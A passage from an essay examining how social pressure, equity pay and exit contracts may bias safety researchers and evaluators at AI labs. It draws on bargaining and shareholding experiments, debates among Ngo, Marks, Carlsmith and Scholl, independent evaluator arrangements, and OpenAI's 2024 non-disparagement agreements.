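The formula leaves out motivated reasoning, since the newcomer doesn't want any particular answer. The evidence for motivated reasoning comes from experiments in which people do want a particular answer. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a $100,000 claim over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The researchers randomly assigned each student to play the plaintiff or the defendant, and asked them all to guess what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. An accurate guess earned money or marks, so the students had a reason to be honest with themselves.

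In the 26 pairs that got no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', a gap of about 70 percent of the $30,560 the judge had awarded. The pairs then had half an hour to settle out of court, with legal fees added every five minutes, and 35 percent did not reach a settlement.

The experiment assigned people to sides at random, so a selection effect can't explain the gap. This makes it more useful here than a 1954 study that Babcock and colleagues also describe. In that study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same football game between their colleges, and each group counted fewer offences by its own team than the other group did. Those students had chosen their college, much as researchers choose a lab, so a selection effect is harder to rule out.

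Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. They also report it among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, who negotiate for real, so experience doesn't seem to cure it. Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to cure it either. In their earlier experiments, people who had been told about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

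In the other 23 pairs of the lawsuit experiment, the researchers asked each student to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The gap shrank to $4,676, which is small enough to be chance, and only one pair failed to settle. The instructions also mentioned that judges' rulings often disappoint both sides, so some students may have adjusted their guesses to match. But since warnings alone had done nothing before, the list itself probably caused most of the reduction.

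It is hard to know how much of this carries over to a career. The students held their roles for about an hour and had no colleagues to please, but they still became biased. A researcher spends years at the lab and has friends there. On the other hand, playing a plaintiff invites partisanship, whereas a safety researcher's job is partly to look for weaknesses in the lab's own systems, which resembles the exercise that removed the bias. But listing a model's flaws is different from listing reasons the lab shouldn't exist, and few people's jobs include the second.

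The dollar figures certainly don't apply to AI labs. They measure the gap between two opposed sides, with no neutral group for comparison, so they don't show how far each side had moved. The students could also learn the right answer at the end.

### Ngo's argument about convenient reasoning

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) describes motivated reasoning at the labs from personal experience. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of OpenAI's appeal. He argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to speed up AI while telling themselves and others that they were making it safer.

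His explanation starts with how they justified their work. They wanted to do whatever would most improve the outcome, so they compared what would happen if they did a piece of research with what would happen if they didn't. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, and there are always many plausible stories about it, so a researcher who wants to do the work can concentrate on a story in which it helps.

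His main example is the "overhang". If computer chips accumulate faster than methods for using them improve, a breakthrough in methods could cause a sudden and dangerous jump because the chips needed to exploit it already exist. Some researchers concluded that it was safer to make progress now, while systems were weak, and leave less unused computing power for a later breakthrough to exploit. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that investing more in language models now would significantly slow progress later.

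Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would limit progress. If people do this for enough parts, nothing is left to limit progress. The supply of chips was the most plausible remaining limit, but AI investment has since grown so large that, by a figure Ngo cites, it accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

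Ngo recalls Sam Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of chips. Ngo says he flinched from the thought that he should stop taking Altman at his word, and only let himself think it after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. He also reread Shimi's 2020 question about OpenAI and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he was afraid that the safety community would alienate the company.

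Ngo's confessions are good evidence about him but weaker evidence about his colleagues. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied that he had argued against such reasoning at the time, and had said "i told you so" when news of the chip investment came out. He agreed with much of the essay but didn't think it described him.

Other replies defended the overhang argument. One commenter said Ngo had misunderstood it, because everyone agreed that pushing AI forward would bring dangerous systems sooner, and the argument was only that they would then improve more slowly because fewer chips would exist. Suppose, for illustration, that pushing now brings nearly dangerous AI in 2030, three years before it becomes overwhelming. Without the push, it arrives in 2034, but so many chips are available by then that it becomes overwhelming after only one year. The push would mean four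 fewer years of general preparation but two more years of working with the systems that matter most.

That argument is coherent and could be right, but it depends on the dates and on how useful each kind of year is, and a researcher who enjoys the work can choose estimates that favour it. Another reader, who had once found the argument extremely convincing, said that recent events counted against it. People who make the argument also don't always reach the conclusion they want. Expert 6, one of the advisers 80,000 Hours consulted, made a version of it about spending, listed its limits, and still concluded that publishing work on the main obstacles to human-level AI probably did more harm than good.

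Ngo names Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei as people whose work or arguments went wrong in this way. No reply in the discussion is identifiably from any of them, though Ngo notes that Christiano said he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The fullest answer from someone at a lab came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check).

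Marks accepted parts of Ngo's argument. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change his own if those choices had made things worse. He also thought the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect. But he didn't think Ngo had shown that the choices made things worse overall, because the essay gave so little weight to their benefits. For instance, today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which makes them easier to monitor. Marks thought AI built in other ways might have been less safe.

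Ngo answered that weighing benefits against harms would require the comparisons that he thinks nobody can make reliably. His claim was about how people had reasoned. He proposed that the community treat appeals to unobservable alternatives as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them had shown integrity by acting against their own interests, such as by publicly opposing a boss. A commenter objected that such a strict rule would exclude too many good plans, and preferred to let people reason honestly about alternatives and accept that some would fool themselves.

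I think the commenter's objection matters less than a problem with the theory itself.

Another reader pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton both left OpenAI for a small research group, which would be odd if prestige had corrupted them. Ngo replied that the rewards of a lab job diminish after a few years, so leaving was consistent with his account. If his account fits both staying and leaving, it is about as flexible as the reasoning he criticises.

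Guesses about other people's motives can also be wrong. Ngo wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. Ngo withdrew the claim after readers replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, argued that when people do something harmful for money or status, their beliefs have usually shifted first, so that the rewarding option seems harmless or even helpful. He thought intelligence didn't protect them, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. He added that people get little credit for refusing the rewarding option. In early 2023, his own group saw some ways to make language models more capable and didn't write them up, and it then had trouble keeping staff and raising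 money.

### Precautions

Warnings didn't help the business students, so knowing about these effects probably doesn't protect a researcher much. Most proposed precautions involve changing whom the researcher listens to or leaving a record.

Expert 4's advice to keep worried friends and go on reading about the risk belongs to the first kind. In the averaging model, it works only in proportion to the influence those friends and authors have. A monthly dinner with friends is unlikely to balance forty hours a week with lab colleagues. Alternating between labs and other employers, as Expert 1 recommended, completely changes a researcher's contacts for a while. The newcomer who had drifted to 20 percent would return to 40 among people who say 40, provided she was still attached to her original view. Expert 1 also recognized that people might not alternate, because a lab job is comfortable and the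 promotions keep coming.

Writing down one's views before joining a lab makes any later drift visible, though it doesn't prevent it. Joe Carlsmith did this in late 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, shortly before starting work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, wrote that Anthropic might play an important part in that, and said he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but it doesn't read as if they softened it.

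If Carlsmith gives an estimate of 3 percent in 2029, readers will know that his estimate has changed, but not why. He plans to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views, but he declined to promise never to move toward his colleagues' opinions, because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions.

Ngo wants people to go further by saying in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, then publicly admitting when one turns out to be false. This would help with the flexibility he complains about, since a researcher who has named a condition can't quietly replace it with another. He also recommends practices such as bodywork and psychedelic therapy, which he says played a big role in his own case, though he offers no data on them.

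Marks suggested discussing job decisions with thoughtful people who don't work at an AI company, because staff may present the evidence selectively. He also tests his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every lab to read his research. If so, he reasons, he probably isn't doing it just to help Anthropic win. He conceded that he had recently been publishing less, and that this might be a bad sign.

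Researchers could regularly write down the strongest reasons for thinking that their lab is making things worse, much as the students listed the weaknesses in their own case. This precaution has the best experimental support, but hardly anyone in these discussions mentions it. The exercise takes an afternoon. No one has tested whether its effect would last longer than that, or whether people would do it sincerely after five years in the job.

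### The same pressures among pessimists

The averaging model also works in the other direction. Someone who starts at 10 percent and joins a group of people who say 40 settles at 30. If the lab researcher's fall from 40 to 20 is suspect, so is this rise, and the pessimists' estimate shouldn't be treated as the one people hold before anyone influences them.

Pessimistic circles have their own rewards and penalties. One commenter told Ngo that his attacks on the labs had won him plenty of approval, and that he too might be following incentives. Ngo partly agreed, saying readers should be more sceptical of him because he was recommending integrity from a position of money and prestige gained at OpenAI. Another participant said that having worked at a lab, especially on capabilities, considerably damaged a person's reputation in his circle. Kulveit thought that for some people the fear of doom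 comes to override every other motive, and that this is a bad state of mind for research.

A third participant reported deliberately trying not to be close to anyone who works at a lab. This may be a reasonable moral stand, but it undermines the most popular precaution, which is for lab researchers to keep friends who are worried about AI. It also deprives the pessimists of the people most likely to tell them when they are wrong.

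A reader of Carlsmith's post accepted that pessimists are also subject to social bias, but thought it fair to hold lab staff to a higher standard when their employer's product might well destroy the world. That is a good reason to scrutinise lab staff more closely, but it isn't evidence that their estimates are less accurate.

In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee who owns equity said that a person's social and professional surroundings distort judgement far more than shares do, and that even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco matters more. Someone replied that not noticing an influence is weak evidence that it is absent. The most obvious difference between the two communities is money, since a nonprofit that studies AI risk can't give its staff shares that would lose value if the public became alarmed.

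## Salary, equity and the cost of sounding an alarm

OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on its 110 employees in 2025, an average of about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, lists £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares (about two-thirds of the total), and puts the previous year's average at £1.1 million. The 2025 average is a poor guide to what any one person earns, because researchers get the largest packages and the office also employs sales and marketing staff.

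Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have already turned some of their equity into cash. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the total at US$14 billion in June 2026. Staff have kept equity worth far more than that.

### What a warning costs

Salary and equity can influence a safety researcher in three ways. She owns a stake in the company, so she loses money if its value falls. She also loses her future salary and unvested equity if she resigns or the lab fires her. If her contract allows it, the lab may even be able to cancel her vested equity, as OpenAI threatened to do in its exit terms until 2024.

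Suppose a safety researcher has $2 million in vested equity, another $1.2 million that will vest over the next three years, and a salary of $300,000. She publishes a warning about her lab's new model, and the lab's value falls by 1 percent. Her vested equity loses $20,000, which is less than a month's salary. If the lab fires her and she moves to a nonprofit that pays $150,000, she gives up $1.2 million in unvested equity and $450,000 in salary over those three years. If the lab also cancels her vested equity, she loses that $2 million too.

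The lab might do neither, but a threat to cancel can matter even if the lab is unlikely to carry it out. A 1 percent chance of losing $2 million has an expected cost of $20,000, the same as the fall in the share price, and a 10 percent chance has an expected cost of $200,000. Most people would also find a small chance of losing the money for a house more frightening than a certain loss of $20,000.

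The 1 percent fall is invented, but it isn't absurd. *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal) examined companies whose employees had publicly accused them of financial misdeeds. Over five days, their shares fell by an average of 2.8 percent relative to the market, and by 7.3 percent when the accusation was about manipulated earnings. Falls of that size would cost the researcher $56,000 or $146,000. A warning about AI might lower the share price less, because investors have already heard many of them. But if it persuaded the lab to abandon its best model and the company lost half its value, she would lose $1 million.

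The more effective a researcher's warning is, the more money she loses on her equity. If she expects everyone to ignore her, she has little to fear from the share price. But her risk of having the equity cancelled depends on how much the company resents what she said, and a company can resent a warning that changes nothing.

Her colleagues own shares too. A 1% fall in the value of the $232 billion in stock that Anthropic's employees held at its listing would cost them $2.3 billion, or an average of roughly $440,000 each. Even a researcher with no equity would know that her warning could cost individual colleagues more than she earns in a year.

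The threat of cancellation mostly affects what she says, because she can keep her money by staying quiet, without changing her mind. Her stake has its main effect on her beliefs, because it also loses value when other people discover a problem, and her silence can't prevent that. She therefore has a reason to hope the lab's models really are safe, even when nobody asks for her opinion. The income she still expects affects both speech and belief, because she has to stay on good terms with her managers to receive it, and that is easier if she agrees with them.

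Pay may also affect what researchers believe, since someone who keeps quiet for money may later persuade herself that there was nothing to say. But money doesn't keep everyone quiet. IT之家 reported that a safety leader left OpenAI in October 2026, saying that its culture was broken and that AI companies were not nearly careful enough.

### Giving people shares

Economists have tested whether owning shares changes people's opinions, though not at AI labs. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) randomly assigned 1,036 Jewish voters to receive financial assets worth about $50 or $100, and 309 to receive nothing, about six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian stock indices, banks and telecoms companies, and some people got vouchers to invest instead. Each week the owners could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth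 if they didn't enter a decision, which gave them a good reason to follow the market.

Jha and Shayo sent no political messages and asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys. At the end, they asked the owners what researchers could learn from the study, and only one owner mentioned the election.

The offer of assets made people 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to vote for the right-wing parties that were sceptical of peace negotiations, which 36 percent of the control group voted for. It also made them 4 to 6 points more likely to vote for the left-wing parties that wanted to restart negotiations, which 25 percent of the control group voted for. Jha and Shayo still found an effect on voting intentions a year later.

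Peace talks tend to raise share prices in the region, but the shareholders seemed to have changed their minds about policy rather than voted for financial gain. Jha and Shayo had cashed out about a third of them before election day, and the effect was at least as strong in that group. Assets worth $50 also had almost as large an effect as assets worth $100. Owners had become more willing to accept specific concessions and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy. Jha and Shayo call this part of their analysis exploratory because it splits the sample into smaller groups.

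This is good evidence that a small shareholding can change people's sincere opinions and not just what they say. It is much less clear that the change was a distortion, because the shareholders had spent weeks watching how politics moved markets and may have learned something true. If equity affects lab researchers in the same way, by directing their attention, then selling their shares wouldn't reverse the effect. Paying them in cash instead might not prevent it either, since their colleagues would still talk about the company's valuation.

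We also can't estimate the effect at a lab by scaling up the experiment's results. The researcher in the example has 40,000 times as much stock as someone given $50 of it, and she works for the company that issued it. Doubling the stake from $50 to $100 made little difference to the voters, but enough stock to pay for a house may create a motive that $100 doesn't.

A later field experiment, *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021), found that people who invested moved to the right on questions of merit, personal responsibility and equality. This suggests that owning shares can change people's values as well as their forecasts. But a shift in views on equality is only weak evidence that owning shares would make people care less about an AI catastrophe.

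### Stock options and whistleblowers

The nearest evidence about speech comes from research on accounting fraud. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied 663 companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011. They asked whether such companies gave ordinary employees more stock options, and whether the options kept employees quiet.

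Posner (2016) reports that companies accused of misreporting granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares during the alleged misreporting, compared with 1.62 percent at companies that nobody had accused. The accused companies had granted 2.17 percent before the misreporting started, and they granted 1.67 percent after it came out. During the misreporting, companies where an employee blew the whistle granted options on 1.37 percent of their shares, while those where no employee did granted 2.44 percent, or 78 percent more.

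Rajgopal said in a university press release that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). The data don't establish this effect, because nobody assigned the stock options at random. The paper describes its evidence as circumstantial, since the researchers couldn't observe why employees did or didn't speak up. Richard Sloan, an accounting scholar, went further in his published *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calling the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

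The press release contains a rival explanation. According to the research, companies with arrogant cultures are more likely both to misreport and to pay people in stock. Employees at an arrogant company may also be afraid to complain. In that case, the culture would produce the whole pattern even if the options had no effect.

The study is also hard to apply to safety researchers because they have more room for motivated reasoning than accountants do. An accountant who sees invented revenue knows that it is wrong and probably illegal, whereas a safety researcher who thinks a test is too weak usually has only a judgement, which an honest colleague may dispute. The study measures only whether anybody blew the whistle, so it can't distinguish employees who saw the fraud and kept quiet from those who never let themselves see it.

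When employees can sell their stock may also affect whether they speak up. In an experiment, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018, *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*) compared managers who received restricted stock, which the owner can't sell freely, with managers whose stock had no restrictions. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2021) summarises the research as suggesting that restricted stock may encourage whistleblowing when there is a large reward for it. A plausible reason is that people who can't sell for years want the company to fix a problem before it grows, while people who can sell soon do best if the problem stays hidden until they have sold.

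The limits on when lab employees can sell their equity might therefore do some good, because they give a researcher a selfish reason to report a danger that would eventually ruin the company. That reason doesn't apply to a danger that falls mostly on other people while the company prospers.

### Paying evaluators in cash

In September 2024, Adam Scholl, who had criticised OpenAI in the 2022 discussion, published *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. He wrote that labs pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the lab stopped building and releasing models, so roughly everyone responsible for sounding the alarm could lose a huge amount of money by doing it. Scholl thought labs could avoid this simply by paying those people in cash.

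One reader replied that labs might use equity because they don't have enough cash. Another estimated that if a lab pays its mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, replacing the equity of a thousand people would take another $600 million a year in cash. But Scholl was proposing this only for evaluators, and by the same estimate 50 of them would need about $30 million a year. Companies that are doing well can also sell the equity to investors and give their staff the proceeds. The objection is now very weak for Anthropic, at least. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing for the company's stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion on hand.

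Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The people with the most influence over a release include the lab's leaders, who own the most stock. Researchers also change teams. If an engineer with $5 million in shares becomes an evaluator, she must sell them or keep the conflict of interest. If an evaluator hopes to join an engineering team next year, she is already thinking about the equity she would get there. One commenter warned that a special pay scheme would make people reluctant to move into or out of these jobs. Another would have preferred that no technical or policy employee hold equity. That would remove the need to define an evaluator, but it would bring back most of the $600 million.

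Cash can also keep people quiet. An evaluator who earns $900,000 a year in cash doesn't care much about the share price, but she still loses that income if the lab fires her. Scholl's proposal would remove her stake in the company's value and leave the lab with no equity to cancel, but it wouldn't make her less dependent on future pay.

A commenter who had once suggested a similar scheme, in which labs pay evaluators in cash rather than stock, gave what they considered the best argument against it. If an evaluator owns as much stock as everybody else, she would lose a lot of money by making a recommendation that wrecks the share price, so her colleagues can see that she means it. Her colleagues will also think of her as one of them, and may be more willing to accept a decision that hurts the company. Someone replied that this was backwards, because a lab ought to act on an evaluator's estimate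 by rules it has set in advance, and a process is broken if its outcome depends on how much the evaluator personally suffers. The commenter agreed but didn't expect labs to have a process that good, and still concluded that they should pay evaluators in cash.

Owning equity in a lab makes a safety researcher more believable when she says a model is dangerous, but less believable when she says it is safe. Labs release many models and withdraw very few, so evaluators mostly have to say that models are safe.

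How a financial stake affects a warning's credibility also depends on who is listening. In a later discussion, one participant pointed out that outsiders often dismiss warnings from lab staff as advertising, because they think talk of extinction makes the product sound powerful. People who believe this won't think an evaluator is sacrificing money by raising an alarm, so they would find it easier to trust someone with no stake. Inside the company, though, it could help an evaluator to be able to tell colleagues that her own shares will suffer along with theirs.

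Readers suggested more inventive kinds of pay. One was "windfall equity", which would be worth something only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Another was to pay evaluators nothing until they were proved right, and then give them an enormous prize. Someone objected that only people with other income could afford to take such a job. The prize also couldn't reward an evaluator for correctly predicting the end of the world, because nobody would be left to receive it.

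### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

When Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was going to Anthropic to work on Claude's character, Scholl asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity. Scholl thought one of the most basic precautions in such a job was to make sure that concluding further training or release was unsafe would not mean losing huge sums.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. An employee with equity could lose money by choosing safety, and a lot of it by choosing to drop out of the race. He said that refusing the equity would do much to solve this, but he planned to accept it for now. One reason was that he could give money away, and he thought that many people who share his aims should probably be glad that some Anthropic employees had kept their equity, depending on how much they donate and to whom. He also wanted security, the freedom to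 choose and fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons weren't altruistic.

Carlsmith was also unsure what rule he would be promoting by refusing equity. A lab could pay its safety staff the same total in cash, as Scholl wanted, but no employee can arrange that alone. If safety researchers turned down their equity, they would take a very large pay cut that capabilities researchers didn't. Carlsmith thought many strong researchers care somewhat about safety and also quite a lot about money, and that a pay gap would push them toward capabilities work. Fewer researchers would then work on safety, though those who stayed might have purer motives.

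Carlsmith said he would keep thinking about whether to hold the equity, and would sell it or give it up if he changed his mind. He also intended to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. That is a sensible precaution against needing the money, but he might still want it. Postponing the decision also has a drawback, because by the time he makes it he will have more to give up and will have spent longer at the company. He recognised that the conflict of interest would exist even before any shares vested, since he would know what he stood to get by staying.

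The Anthropic employee who thought social surroundings were a far bigger source of bias than shares defended the choice more strongly, citing personal experience. Pledging half the equity to charity had felt like an easy decision, and the employee couldn't remember ever thinking about the shares while arguing inside Anthropic for things that would be commercially costly. The employee added that someone really motivated by money would have put more effort into tax planning.

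A critic objected that people often don't notice what sways them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, and named some pressures that felt stronger: having a stable and prestigious job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and enjoying access to inside information.

The bargaining experiments suggest that the critic is right about introspection, but the employee's comparison could still be correct. Nobody has measured the effects of both equity and colleagues on the same researchers.

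Another participant accepted that colleagues probably influence researchers more than equity does, and concluded that researchers should refuse the equity and also plan for their colleagues' influence. This seems right, because a lab can change how it pays someone with one new contract, but nobody can work among people without being affected by them. If the bias from equity is much easier to remove, it may be the one to remove first, even though it is probably smaller.

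One reader thought the discussion itself showed that something had already gone wrong, because anyone whose judgement equity could sway was wrong for the job. The reply was that the choice will rarely look like one between money and human survival. People are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will seldom be obvious that survival is at stake, or that a particular action would help. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when things are that unclear, so a rule about pay is more useful than a search for incorruptible staff.

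### Pledging the money to charity

The employee who defended holding equity had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and expected to donate most of the rest. Anthropic matches such gifts. By the employee's account, it adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early staff give, on up to half their equity, and one dollar for each dollar that later staff give, on up to a quarter of theirs. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense related to this giving.

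A pledge reduces what the employee can personally gain, but it doesn't stop the employee from wanting the share price to rise. An early employee with $2 million in equity who pledges half keeps $1 million, and the charities can expect $1 million from the pledge and $3 million from the match. If Anthropic pays the match in shares, the amount that depends on the share price rises from $2 million to $5 million. A 50 percent fall before anyone sells would then cost the employee $500,000 and the charities $2 million.

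The employee acknowledged that pledged money is still a source of bias, but argued that giving up one's own shares would hardly reduce it, because colleagues hold vastly more equity and want to fund similar causes. By this reasoning, someone who cares about those causes has about 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed without shares as with them. If that is right, the concern about bias also applies to researchers who have never owned equity but want the same charities to have money.

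Charitable motives can even increase a person's financial stake in the lab. The employee believed that many colleagues who had been able to sell some shares early had used the proceeds to exercise more of their options, for the tax advantages and the chance to donate more later. A reader objected that there was no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ended before the money was spent.

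A pledge would reduce the conflict more if the employee immediately transferred the shares to a charity that sold them right away. That was difficult while Anthropic was private. The listing has made it easier, although employees still can't sell all their shares.

### Evaluators from outside

Anthropic already accepts Scholl's principle for some people who oversee it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board, as having "financially disinterested trustees". But Mowshowitz read the filing as meaning that the founders and employees, who own a great deal of stock, can together overrule the trust.

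In the autumn of 2026, two labs tried another way to get judgements from people who held no equity in them. That October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

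In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The six people at Anthropic work for METR, so their salaries don't come from the lab they are judging. METR has said that it took no payment from labs for its evaluations, although it accepted free access and computing credits. Evaluators on these terms have no equity from the lab, so they aren't waiting for any to vest and the lab has none to cancel. If a METR report halved Anthropic's share price, the evaluator who wrote it would still earn the same salary. This arrangement removes more pressure than Scholl's proposal would, because the lab can't fire the evaluator either. But anyone has been able to buy Anthropic shares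 since November, so the evaluators' employers need rules that bar evaluators from owning them.

When evaluators work for an outside organisation, part of their dependence on the lab shifts to that organisation. A bank can't remove a government examiner, but a lab that has invited evaluators in can decline to renew the arrangement. A METR employee considering a harsh report has to think about whether her colleagues will still have access next year. METR's position is stronger because it works at both companies and could survive losing one, though the other would be watching what happened.

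An evaluator that sells services to labs has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because it depends on future contracts much as an employee depends on future salary. Goodfire, one of the groups assessing OpenAI, also has OpenAI's rival Anthropic as a shareholder. Anthropic invested in 2025, and its stake could instead bias Goodfire against OpenAI.

Anthropic's employees are about to give away large sums, and nonprofits that work on AI safety are natural recipients. If a nonprofit evaluator came to rely on those gifts, its budget would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, even if no employee ever tried to influence a report. It could refuse donations from lab staff, but it would lose some of the donors who care most about its work.

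Individual evaluators may also want a job at the lab one day. A lab salary of £2.3 million a year, or anything near it, is far more than most nonprofits can offer. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined, and evaluators could promise a similar wait.

None of this addresses social pressure from colleagues. An evaluator whose access is closer to an employee's spends more of her week among employees, which exposes her more to the social pressures that the Anthropic employee thought were stronger than money. METR could rotate its evaluators between the lab and its own office every few months, but they would then leave the lab just as they had learned where to look.

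## Contracts that limit what staff and former staff may say

Contracts are written documents, so outsiders know much more about how labs use them than about how colleagues or shares influence staff. Most of this information became public during a few weeks in 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team responsible for finding ways to control superintelligent AI, both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left with a friendly message. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned, and several days later he wrote that he thought the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture. Former colleagues who might have explained what was going on said nothing.

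Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, gave a reason for former employees' silence. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. By her account, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or signed and then violated it, could lose all their vested equity.

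Five days later Vox, the news site that ran her story, published the paperwork. In the opening letter, OpenAI tells departing employees that they must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue over the job. Anyone who signs OpenAI's version (OpenAI, 2024) makes that promise and also agrees not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, its staff or its investors "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The non-disparagement promise has no end date and no exception for true statements.

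The employee must also keep the terms secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If her husband tells a friend, she is liable. In return, she gets only to keep the equity she has already earned. If OpenAI can show that she broke the agreement, it can take the equity back and recover its losses and legal fees. A private arbitrator would decide the dispute, rather than a judge or jury.

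It is hard to tell exactly what the clause forbids. Suppose a journalist asks a former researcher whether she trusts OpenAI's safety tests. If she says no, she has criticised the company, but perhaps she was only answering honestly and her answer wasn't "calculated" to harm anyone's reputation. She can't post the clause online to ask how others interpret it. With a few million dollars at stake, she will probably decline the interview.

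The letter gave people 60 days to sign, but Vox reviewed two cases in which the documents expired after seven. One employee asked for another week, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another wanted two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

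Most people signed. One who didn't hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then made a different threat. It wrote that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the main way for staff to sell. He would still own his units, but he might wait years to get any money for them. The documents that set up OpenAI's holding company gave it complete discretion over who could sell. They also let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it fired to zero.

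### Altman's reply and the release of former staff

The day after the first story, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not people signed. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it. He said this was one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running the company.

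Vox reported no case in which OpenAI had cancelled anyone's equity. This is weak reassurance, because a company has no need to cancel equity if departing staff sign the agreement.

Altman's claim that he didn't know about the provision is harder to accept. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day demand, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the holding company's documents, which included the powers over vested equity. Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge, and OpenAI didn't directly answer. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), of the same date, opens with a notice that the company's duty to its mission comes before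 any obligation to make a profit.

The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, because chief executives do sign long documents they haven't read closely. Some former staff are sure he did know. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" of the practice. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, though he presumably also had better information than most people.

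On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. The next day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former employees in a message that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so.

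One former employee wanted to announce their release, then noticed that the email lifted the ban on criticism but apparently left the secrecy clause in place. They could now criticise OpenAI but couldn't say that they had been under an agreement not to. They wrote back to ask for permission, got it, and wondered how many others had stayed quiet instead of asking.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. He later told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it. He kept it after OpenAI's reversal.

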